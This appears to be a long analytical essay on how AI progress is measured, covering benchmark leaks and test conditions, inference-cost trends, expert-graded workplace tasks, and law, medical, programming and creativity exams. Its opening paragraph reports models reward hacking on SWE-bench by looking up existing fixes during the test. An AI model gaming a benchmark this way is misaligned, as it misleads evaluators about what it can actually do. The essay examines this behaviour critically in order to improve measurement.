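OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probe found fewer and milder leaks there. However, models can still look up answers during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from looking up the existing fix in the project's history or online. Scores dropped sharply once testers blocked both. Newer models gain more from these lookups because they are better at searching.

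### More attempts, more tools and more money

A model's score on a fixed set of questions depends on how the test is run and scored. Kaliaperumal gave one small model 100 arithmetic problems. It solved 58 when it gave one answer to each. Taking the most common of four answers raised the score to 62, and counting a problem as solved if any of the four was right raised it to 79. If last year's report used the first rule and this year's used the third, the same model would appear to have gained 21 points.

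Changing test conditions also affect the history of SWE-bench Verified scores. Kaliaperumal fits a trend in which the odds of solving a task multiply by 5.8 each year, but some scores come from companies' own tests and others from independent ones, and the tests used different supporting software. The trend therefore reflects both better models and changes in how people ran them.

Spending is the easiest of these conditions to measure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running several benchmarks on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, depending on the benchmark, because the best models were larger and produced more text before answering.

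The researchers then estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among models that offered the best value at some price, but by only 0.68 a year after accounting for cost. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Roughly half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending.

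That share varies a lot with the test and the sample. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the same adjustment lowered the yearly rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. It made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond. However, the cost of those models rose over time, and seven are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

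Researchers can track the cost of reaching a fixed score instead of how far scores have risen. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, did this for Epoch AI with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when the ability is new. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a record score at first falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) gives an example from the same research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell about 725-fold in under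 18 months, much faster than the average.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with wide margins of error. Their estimate for GPQA Diamond was a factor of 5.3, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar range. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where scoring 27% took about 43 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Each token had become more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

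The price of any given level of performance has fallen, but the best performance has become more expensive. Companies whose needs stay the same should therefore see their bills fall, while those that always want the best model may pay more.

Measures of falling cost don't hit a ceiling as scores do, but leaked answers distort them too. If a small, cheap model has memorised a test, the cost of reaching a given score appears to fall sharply. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

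*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the advertised prices of thousands of models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination changed that yearly figure by 0.49 but barely changed the ranking of models, so a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable rate. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Roodman's much faster fall describes the cheapest way to reach a given score, which many buyers don't look for.

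### What each remedy gives up

Keeping questions private protects them from the usual leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. It is also expensive, as Zhang and colleagues paid experts $48,700 to prepare their questions. They have since published the whole bank, so others can check it, but future models can also train on it.

Introducing new questions frequently gives them less time to leak, but the difficulty of the test can drift, as METR found when a new task list changed its measured doubling time. Anchor items can correct for this drift, but they are the most likely questions to leak because testers keep reusing them.

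A wide range of difficulty keeps a test useful for longer, because weak models can solve the easy questions while strong ones still fail the hard ones. But most of the test's questions will be far too easy or far too hard for any one model, so it needs many more of them to score that model as precisely as a narrower test would. Leaks make this worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the remaining information in an old public test comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked.

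The most informative remedy for measuring a rate of change is to rerun old models on new questions, so that old and new models can be compared on both sets. This costs money and depends on companies keeping old models available. New questions can also be unfair to old models. A model trained in 2023 can't know about software from 2026, and its failures on questions about that software would make progress look faster than it was.

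Developers could help by checking their training data for test questions and publishing the results. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* cites a survey that found only 9 of 30 prominent models came with such information in October 2024. Even a thorough check would probably miss many paraphrased questions.

Testers can also publish the cost of every result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and shows how the score changes when the same model reasons for longer. A single number can't summarize such results, because one model may be better at $1 a task and another at $100. Testers could get a single number by fixing the budget in either dollars or computing, but both make comparisons over time harder. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, so a fixed dollar budget buys more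 computing at each test, while a fixed amount of computing may not allow the long reasoning that a newer model needs to do its best.

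## Everyday work tasks graded by people in the job

Programs can't grade some work, such as a lesson plan or a reply to an angry customer, so researchers measure AI progress on it by paying people with experience of the job to judge what the models produce. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more occupations than any other study of this kind. The group, MIT FutureTech, published first results in March 2026 based on 17,205 gradings and a revision in July based on 60,845. Several of the main figures changed, which helps readers judge how firm they are.

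### How the MIT study graded work

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened 18,786 task descriptions and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words. In one, a restaurant's till has broken, and a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five, with half-price starters and different taxes on food and alcohol. In another, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

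The July version covers 12,078 assignments from 6,648 tasks. The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. All the models received the same prompt and a 700-word limit. Each grader lived in the United States, had at least six months' experience in the occupation and marked five models' answers to the same assignment. The researchers didn't tell graders that AI had written the answers.

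Graders rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Scores of 7 or more count as a pass. One bad answer to the restaurant assignment charged each half of a shared starter at the full price of the dish. Graders also estimated how long each assignment would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours.

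Across all models, 60% of answers passed, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The pass rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only tasks that a model can do in writing.

### A fast doubling and a slow gain

In the March version, Mertens and colleagues reported that the best models' success on tasks of 3 to 4 hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, and the failure rate halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years, depending on task length. In the July version, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to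 2.8 years.

A doubling time of 2.7 months means that task length grows about 22-fold a year. It seems odd that the same models should need more than two years to halve their failures, but both figures come from one fitted curve:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀T + 0.411R

Here P is the chance that an answer passes, T is the task's length in minutes, and R is the model's release date in years since the start of 2023. A year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, and making a task ten times as long subtracts 0.308. The curve gives these success rates.

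| Task length | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| 1 hour | 62% | 71% | 9 |
| 4 hours | 58% | 68% | 10 |
| 24 hours | 52% | 62% | 10 |

In mid-2024, models succeeded 60% of the time on tasks about 2 hours long. A year later, they had the same success rate on tasks about 46 hours long. Yet their success rate on 2-hour tasks rose only from 60% to 69% over that year. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which models succeed 60% of the time.

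The doubling time in months is 12 × 0.308 × log₁₀2 / 0.411, or 2.7. The size of the slope, 0.308, is in the numerator, so a flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time even if the models improve no faster. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −1.08 for METR's 2025 data, which would give a doubling time of 9.5 months with the same yearly gain of 0.411. They therefore prefer to measure pace by the change in success rates, which seems clearly right for this kind of work.

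Changing the standard for success can make progress look faster on one measure and slower on the other. When only work better than an average worker's counts as a success, the doubling time falls to 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years.

The doubling time is also less stable. Between March and July it fell by 29%, although the yearly gain in log-odds rose by only 11%. The rest of the fall came from a flatter slope. The March figures of 50% and 65% need some caution, because the curve fitted in March gives about 56% and 67% for a 3.5-hour task. The larger rise, from 50% to 65%, probably comes from the study's separate quarterly estimates, which are noisier.

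### Abrupt gains on a few tasks, or gradual gains on many

Mertens and colleagues contrast two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model can suddenly do tasks that were slightly too long for earlier models, while results on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly change. In a "rising tide", the success rate falls gently with length, and a better model does somewhat better on tasks of every length.

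Success rates seem to rise more abruptly on METR's software tasks. Given how steeply success falls with task length on those tasks and how fast time horizons have grown since 2023, the best available model's success rate on a task would rise from 30% to about 69% in a year, compared with 39% on the MIT curve.

The MIT results resemble a tide in several ways, with AI improving on short and long tasks alike. Models from 2025 did better than earlier ones by about the same amount in log-odds at every task length. In about half of the 22 groups of occupations, the slope relating success to task length was not distinguishable from zero. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones was less even, and was greatest on short tasks.

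Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to surprise workers by suddenly outperforming them on large groups of tasks within a year, but that switching to other written work will offer little protection. The conclusion about surprises goes somewhat further than the data. Suppose that each year, models go from always failing to always succeeding on a tenth of all kinds of task, spread evenly over short and long ones. Average success would rise by 10 points at every length, just as it would if every task improved gradually, but the people who do those tasks would see a sudden change. The study shows that gains are not concentrated at one task length, but it can't show that each task improves gradually, because it averages over thousands of tasks and has few gradings of each.

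### Why METR's curve is steeper

METR's shortest tasks don't explain the difference. Some take only seconds, and nearly every recent model can do them, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changes the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99.

The graders' estimates of task length may also be wrong. Random errors mix short tasks with long ones, which makes any curve look flatter. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. METR's figures for its own researchers' estimates imply a typical error of only about a factor of 2, so random errors probably explain only part of the gap. The simulation doesn't cover errors that grow with task length. If graders count days of waiting and meetings as part of the longest tasks, they will overestimate those tasks' length, and the curve will be too flat.

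Lenient grading could have the same effect. If graders wrongly pass 40% of flawed answers, a true success rate that falls from 80% on short tasks to 20% on long ones will seem to fall only from 88% to 52%, and a true gain of 15 points a year will look like 9. The grades separate weak and strong models rather poorly, which is one reason to suspect leniency or noise. On a task of median length, the fitted pass rate is 56% for models with up to 100 billion parameters and 64% for larger ones, even though the smaller models include some very weak ones, such as Llama 2 7B. But they also include GPT-5 mini, so size is only a rough guide to ability here.

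Mertens and colleagues give more weight to the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with a definite right answer, while theirs are open-ended and come from across the economy. But subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their data is −0.29, close to the average for all occupations.

The form of the tasks is a more promising explanation. A long software task requires a model to carry out many steps, and one mistake can make the program fail. In the MIT study, answers are limited to 700 words, even for tasks that take a person a week. A grader who reads a page and a half about a leadership programme can't see most of the details that would take up the week, or the mistakes a model would make in them. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit would, if anything, hurt models on long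 tasks and so make the curve steeper. They also point out that 84% of answers were under 600 words. This shows the limit rarely cut answers short, but it doesn't show that a short answer amounts to a week's work.

### The projection to 2029

In March, Mertens and colleagues projected that models would complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. In July, they projected 88% to 97% by 2030, or 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's. The March and July projections agree fairly well, since the July curve gives 87% for a 24-hour task and 94% for a 5-minute one at the start of 2029.

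These figures assume that the log-odds of success keep rising at the same yearly rate and that the slope stays the same. Fitting a different type of curve gave similar results. The projections cover tasks that come with all the necessary information, and work passes if it is minimally sufficient. At a 90% success rate, someone still has to find the one answer in ten that isn't usable. Inconsistent grading could keep the measured success rate below 100% however good the models become.

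The projection is better read as a continuation of the 2024–2025 trend than as a limit. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. But the newest models they tested date from August 2025, and METR's time horizons have kept growing fast since then. If the yearly gain in log-odds had doubled in mid-2025, success on a 4-hour task would reach 97% by the start of 2029 instead of the projected 90%.

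### GDPval: models against professionals

Graders in the MIT study see no human work to compare the answers with. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025), experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and were written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to prepare a price quote, as a spreadsheet, for a buyer of medical equipment.

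GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by Epoch AI, reported that the top score by February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. The models came out about 19 months apart, so the score rose by about 38 points a year, roughly four times as fast as success rates in the MIT study.

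Better conditions may account for some of this. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort, more context and better supporting software all raise GDPval scores, while the MIT study ran every model with default settings. The scoring rule probably matters too. MIT graders judged about half of all answers, including those from models weaker than GPT-4o, to be at least as good as an average worker's. On GDPval, GPT-4o matched or beat a professional less than a seventh of the time. The tasks differ and GDPval's professionals are more experienced than average, but graders also tend to rate work higher when they have nothing to compare it with.

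Comparisons of later models are harder to interpret. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include many other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an adaptation, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 4.8 led the June table with 1890 points. Because the comparisons include no human work, the ratings can't show whether models have moved further ahead of professionals.

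Newer models don't always do better on GDPval-AA. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's second version, although it scored 6 points higher on the company's general index. A 45-point Elo gap means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

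### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI test AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the average price was $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

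When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.2% in early 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives the top score as 16.1%, the figure first published. The best result rose from 6 of 240 projects to 38 in under nine months, far more than chance could explain.

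But the testing conditions also improved. The original tests allowed one hour and $30 per project, while the July tests allowed up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The July tests also added a second AI agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision, which the Center found especially useful. Longer time limits and better software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%, so they can't explain the rise after that. The critic and the larger budgets might explain some of it, and the published scores don't include an older model tested with both.

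Human grading is expensive, so the Center tried an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on four earlier systems, which human graders had given a combined score of 3.3%, then used it on newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but would have greatly exaggerated the rate of progress. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI models are poor at operating the software needed to do so.

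The index also adds to the dispute over task length, because success does not fall as projects get longer and if anything rises slightly. Lenient grading probably does not explain this, since evaluators rejected more than 80% of even the best model's work. A model may fail at transcribing music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding or digital art that would take a person hours. With so few successes, a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed, but the result supports the view that human time is a good measure of difficulty mainly in fields such as coding.

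### Why the scores are so far apart

| | MIT study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Up to 700 words of text | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, audio, designs and 3D models |
| Average human time | 10.6 hours | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | Usable without edits | As good as a professional's work, or better | A client would accept it as at least as good as a freelancer's |
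| Early score | About 60% (mid-2024) | 13.7% (GPT-4o) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Later score | Just over 70% (late 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The MIT scores are for tasks of 1.5 hours. Task length doesn't explain the pattern well, because the MIT tasks take longer on average than GDPval's, and length has little effect on success in two of the three tests. The kind of output matters more. Models are much better at text than at video or 3D design, and the software provided for the Remote Labor Index was often weaker than what professionals use. Scale Labs' analysis of early failures found amateurish quality in 45.6% of them and incomplete work in 35.7%. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, which are less of a risk when a model answers in plain text, were found in 17.6%.

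The starting level also affects how fast progress looks in points, since GDPval scores passed through the middle of their range in 2025 while Remote Labor Index scores were still near the floor. On the log-odds scale, the best score on the index rose by about 2 in under nine months, compared with 2.9 in 19 months on GDPval and 0.4 a year in the MIT study. The rise on the index partly reflects better elicitation, because of the changes in testing conditions.

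In all three tests, the model gets complete instructions at the start and is graded on what it hands in at the end. Employees usually have to find out what the client wants, respond to feedback and work within their company's rules. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models that score highly to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

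## Examinations and psychological tests taken by successive models

An examination comes with a standard because many students have taken it and examiners have marked it many times, whereas people who grade workplace tasks have to decide for themselves what counts as good enough. Researchers who give exams to successive models can therefore report progress in terms most readers understand, such as a rise from a C to an A. But the standard was made for people, and it works less well for models that score above most of them.

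### Law exams graded on the students' curve

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have given their final exams to three OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* reproduces their summary of the first two rounds. In spring 2025, o3 took eight exams and got three A+s. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades between B+ and D. GPT-5.5 took eight exams in spring 2026, and the professors concluded that it had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse.

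| Grade | o3 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A− | 1 | 2 |
| B+ | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists "three As, two As". One of the two groups has presumably lost its minus signs, and the 2026 column is based on a guess that it was the second. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than o3 either way. If an A+ counts as 4.33, an A as 4, an A− as 3.67 and so on, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.92, or 3.88 if the three As were the A-minuses.

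The claim that GPT-5.5 did worse than o3 depends on leaving out two of o3's lowest grades. One was a B in Administrative Law, because o3's training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled Chevron, a key precedent. The other was a B+ in Secured Transactions, where the professors forgot to give o3 an important part of the instructions. Without those two exams, o3 averaged 4.00, but GPT-5.5's average of 3.92 includes all eight of its exams. A fair comparison would leave out the same courses for both models.

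The grading scale also had too little room left to measure progress at the earlier rate. If GPT-4-turbo's average was in the middle of its range, at about a C, then the average rose by roughly 1.6 grade points in the year and a half to o3. Another year at that pace would have added about 1.1 points, but even eight A+s would have put GPT-5.5 only 0.54 points above o3. However, GPT-5.5 missed the A+ on six of its eight exams, so a much better model could have scored higher, and the ceiling only partly explains why the gain was so small.

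With only eight exams, the difference of 0.13 between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.22, so the grades are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of nearly 0.6. The professors say the plateau may be noise.

Professors also write new questions each year. Grading on a curve corrects for an exam that is harder for everyone, but not for one that is harder only for a model, for instance because it depends on a recent case. A grade also compares the model with that year's class, so if students start to write better answers, a model has to improve just to keep its grade. Professors reward the points they taught, which a model may miss however much law it knows. o3 did slightly worse with 70,000 words of one professor's class notes than without them, though this was tested on only one exam.

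The professors suggest that their results fit a plateau on other legal benchmarks, and Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) gives this some support. On October 1, the top three models on LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks, scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. However, scores this close may also reflect faulty questions. The Maryland series is good evidence of a large improvement up to spring 2025, but it does not settle whether progress in legal analysis slowed in the following year.

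### The same questions in medicine and programming

Some researchers avoid the problem of new questions by giving every model the same ones. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used 107 multiple-choice questions that neurologists wrote from scratch, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers before. Sixteen doctors training in neurology averaged 64.9%. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 53.3%, ChatGPT-4 68.2%, ChatGPT-4o 81.3% and ChatGPT-5 84.1%.

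In the last step, from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, the number of right answers rose from 87 to 90. Almomani and colleagues found this difference far from significant (p = 0.718), using a test that treats the two models' answers as independent. McNemar's test suits repeated questions better, but it would not have found a significant difference either. Even if ChatGPT-5 solved everything that ChatGPT-4o solved and three more, a split that uneven would happen by chance a quarter of the time. ChatGPT-5 would have needed at least six extra right answers, with no new mistakes, to reach the usual threshold for significance.

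The two models got the same score in five of the seven subspecialties. For example, both correctly answered 12 of 17 questions on infections and 10 of 13 on movement disorders. They may have failed the same questions. Those questions could be very hard, or the answer key could be debatable, and a neurologist would have to read them to find out.

Scores on exam questions from Brazil show a similar rise since the first chatbots. Figueiredo, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the Artificial Intelligence large language models*, used 464 questions from the 2024 entrance exams for surgical residencies at six institutions. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 55.4% and ChatGPT 4.0 scored 77.6%. Google's Bard scored 51.1% and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 81.0%. The newer models may have been trained on some of these questions, because the exams were in use in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became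 available in June 2025.

A short exam from a single institution can be misleading. On 46 questions from the Federal University of São Paulo, the new version of ChatGPT answered 24 correctly, compared with 23 for the earlier version. On 82 questions from the University of São Paulo's Ribeirão Preto campus, the number of correct answers rose from 47 to 70. Someone who had only the first exam's results would have concluded that the new version was no better.

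In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave chatbots the whole assessment from their first-year Java programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia, then repeated it a year later. They pasted in the questions in Estonian, with no extra instructions, and marked the first answer by the rules they use for students. The tests and exam questions were the same in 2025 and 2026, but the models behind the chatbots had changed, so the study compares the products as students would find them each year.

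Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score on the final exam rose from 23.82 points out of 33 to 31.01, while Microsoft Copilot's rose from 27.13 to 29.49. Students averaged 26.9. ChatGPT moved from the bottom quarter of the class to the top quarter, though no chatbot reached the top tenth. In 2025 the chatbots gave wrong answers to every question about stacks, a basic way of storing data, but in 2026 they handled such questions well. They still made mistakes about interfaces and abstract classes, which set out what other parts of a program must do. They also struggled with questions that required reading a picture.

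Scores on the programming tests were more erratic because a program got zero if it didn't compile, meaning that the computer couldn't translate it into a form it could run. Copilot's average on the first test fell from 15.85 out of 16 to 10.67 because one of its three programs had a misplaced quotation mark. With the quotation mark corrected, Lepp and Kaimre would have given the program 15 points, for an average of 15.67. Claude lost a third of its marks on the second test by leaving out one line that loads a library. The rule is reasonable for students, who can compile and fix their work before they hand it in, but the chatbots had only one attempt. With three programs per test, a single slip affected a chatbot's average more than a year of progress did.

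The log-odds of a right answer, or of earning a mark, put these series on a common footing.

| Exam | Systems compared | Scores | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | ChatGPT-3.5 and 4o | 53.3% to 81.3% | 1.34 |
| Neurology | ChatGPT-4o and 5 | 81.3% to 84.1% | 0.20 |
| Brazilian residency | ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 | 55.4% to 77.6% | 1.03 |
| Brazilian residency | Bard and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1% to 81.0% | 1.41 |
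| Tartu final exam | ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 | 72% to 94% | 1.79 |
| Tartu final exam | Copilot in 2025 and 2026 | 82% to 89% | 0.60 |

These figures do not support a single rate. ChatGPT gained three times as much as Copilot on the same exam over the same year, presumably in part because OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their models on different schedules. The neurology scores seem to show a sharp slowdown after ChatGPT-4o, while the Tartu scores show the largest gain between 2025 and 2026. The 107 neurology questions are too few to establish a slowdown in medical knowledge, and two Tartu runs a year apart cannot show whether progress in programming sped up, though both changes could be real.

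### Two tests of creativity

Researchers have given models two standard psychological tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns whose meanings are as different as possible, and a program measures how different they are. In the Alternative Uses Task, the test-taker thinks of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a tire.

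Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, ran both tests on 14 models in early 2025 and found no evidence that creativity had increased over the previous 18 to 24 months. They based this finding on comparing only GPT-4o with results that earlier studies had reported for GPT-4 in 2023. On the Divergent Association Task, GPT-4 had done better than about 83% of people in a study by Cropley, while GPT-4o did better than only 43%.

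The result depends heavily on which successor is tested. GPT-4.5, which Haase and colleagues also tested, did better than 75% of people, while the small reasoning model o3-mini did better than only 36%. The wording of the prompt also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 78% of people when the prompt named the test and 49% when it did not. A difference in wording between the 2023 and 2025 studies could therefore have changed the scores as much as a change of model.

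On the Alternative Uses Task, the average originality score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 to 3.67 for GPT-4o. The rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and Haase and colleagues counted it as no change. The 2023 average covered only five objects, and the gain was larger than the typical spread between objects, so the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement. The study provides firmer evidence on the level of creativity. All 14 models beat the average person on this task, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the top 10% of human ones.

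The fall in scores on the Divergent Association Task may not reflect a fall in creativity. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program draw nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored the lists the same way as the models' answers. No family of models beat the random lists at any setting. Psychologists trust the task because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other creativity tests, but that link is weak evidence about the creativity of a system that can score well by picking words at random.

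Nakajima and colleagues then changed the task so that the ten nouns also had to relate to a given word, such as "unity". Smaller models often scored as the most creative on this version, while more advanced ones gave more relevant but less varied words. The researchers suspect that the training that makes models more useful also makes their word choices more conventional. If so, a model's score on the original test could fall because the model had become better at following the point of a question. These results show differences between smaller and more advanced models, not change over time. Haase and colleagues came closest to a retest under one prompt, testing two pairs of successive models released less than a year apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both tests. GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on the Divergent Association Task but worse on the Alternative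 Uses Task, where its average percentile among people was 69, compared with 78 for GPT-4o. Two comparisons over such short periods, one with mixed results, are too little to give a rate of change.

### The OECD's test of adult skills

The OECD tests adults' reading and arithmetic in its Survey of Adult Skills. In 2016 and 2021, it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the survey's questions. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares the two rounds. Nobody ran an AI system on the questions in either round, so the study measures changes in expert opinion about how AI would do on the same test.

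In 2016, eleven experts met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each question, answering yes, maybe or no. In 2021, eleven experts, six of them from the first round, rated their confidence on a five-point scale in an online survey and then discussed the results. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined later for the numeracy questions. The OECD counted a question as solvable if most experts with a definite opinion thought AI could solve it.

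On this measure, AI's expected score in literacy rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. The average adult gets 50% of these questions right. The biggest gain was on the hardest questions, where the share that AI could solve rose from 20% to 68%. When the OECD looked only at the six experts who took part both times, the expected score rose even more, from 48% to 85%, so the increase is unlikely to have come from replacing pessimistic experts with more optimistic ones.

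In numeracy, the expected score fell by 14 points, to 66%, although AI had not become worse at arithmetic. The 2021 instructions asked experts to imagine one system that would take the whole test, and some took this to mean a system that could handle any such problem as flexibly as a person. One expert, Vasile Rus, lowered his rating of AI's chances from an average of 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021, and explained that he now had a more general system in mind. Others pictured a separate program for each kind of question and gave high ratings. Among the six experts who took part twice, the share of moderately hard questions that most of them thought AI could solve rose from 54% to 93%, although their average ratings did not rise significantly.

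The questions were the same both times, so it was the judges' standard that changed. The majority rule made the effect worse because the experts were split almost evenly on many of the harder numeracy questions, where one changed vote could turn a question from solvable to unsolvable.

Experts in both rounds also made forecasts for 2026. The three who did so in 2016 expected AI to solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by then. Their numeracy forecast was lower than the full group's estimate of what AI could already do in 2016, because these three were the group's most sceptical members. In 2021, the forecast for both tests was 100%, meaning that most experts expected AI to solve each question by 2026. The figure would still be 100% if four experts in eleven had said no to every question.

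No one seems to have published scores for 2026 models on these adult-skills questions, so the forecast can't be checked directly. The OECD now runs models itself, and its *Putting AI to the test* compares GPT models with 15-year-olds on reading, mathematics and science tasks from its school survey, PISA. The Italian national school tests are another rough substitute. In *Disce aut Deficere* (2024), large models averaged about 81% on them, but no model could answer most of the questions in one category.

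Models have improved much since then, and those that earn top grades in law exams would probably get nearly all the literacy questions right. Numeracy is less certain, because some of those questions use images, and all five chatbots in the Tartu study had trouble with pictures in 2026. But four of the five were free versions, so the best available models may do better. The 2021 forecast was probably about right for text, and the 2016 forecast for the hardest questions was probably too low.

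### What a pass mark can't measure

Exams give good evidence that models went from scoring below the typical student or trainee to scoring above them within two or three years. They give much weaker evidence about the pace since then, partly because people tend to compare results with a human standard that models have already passed.

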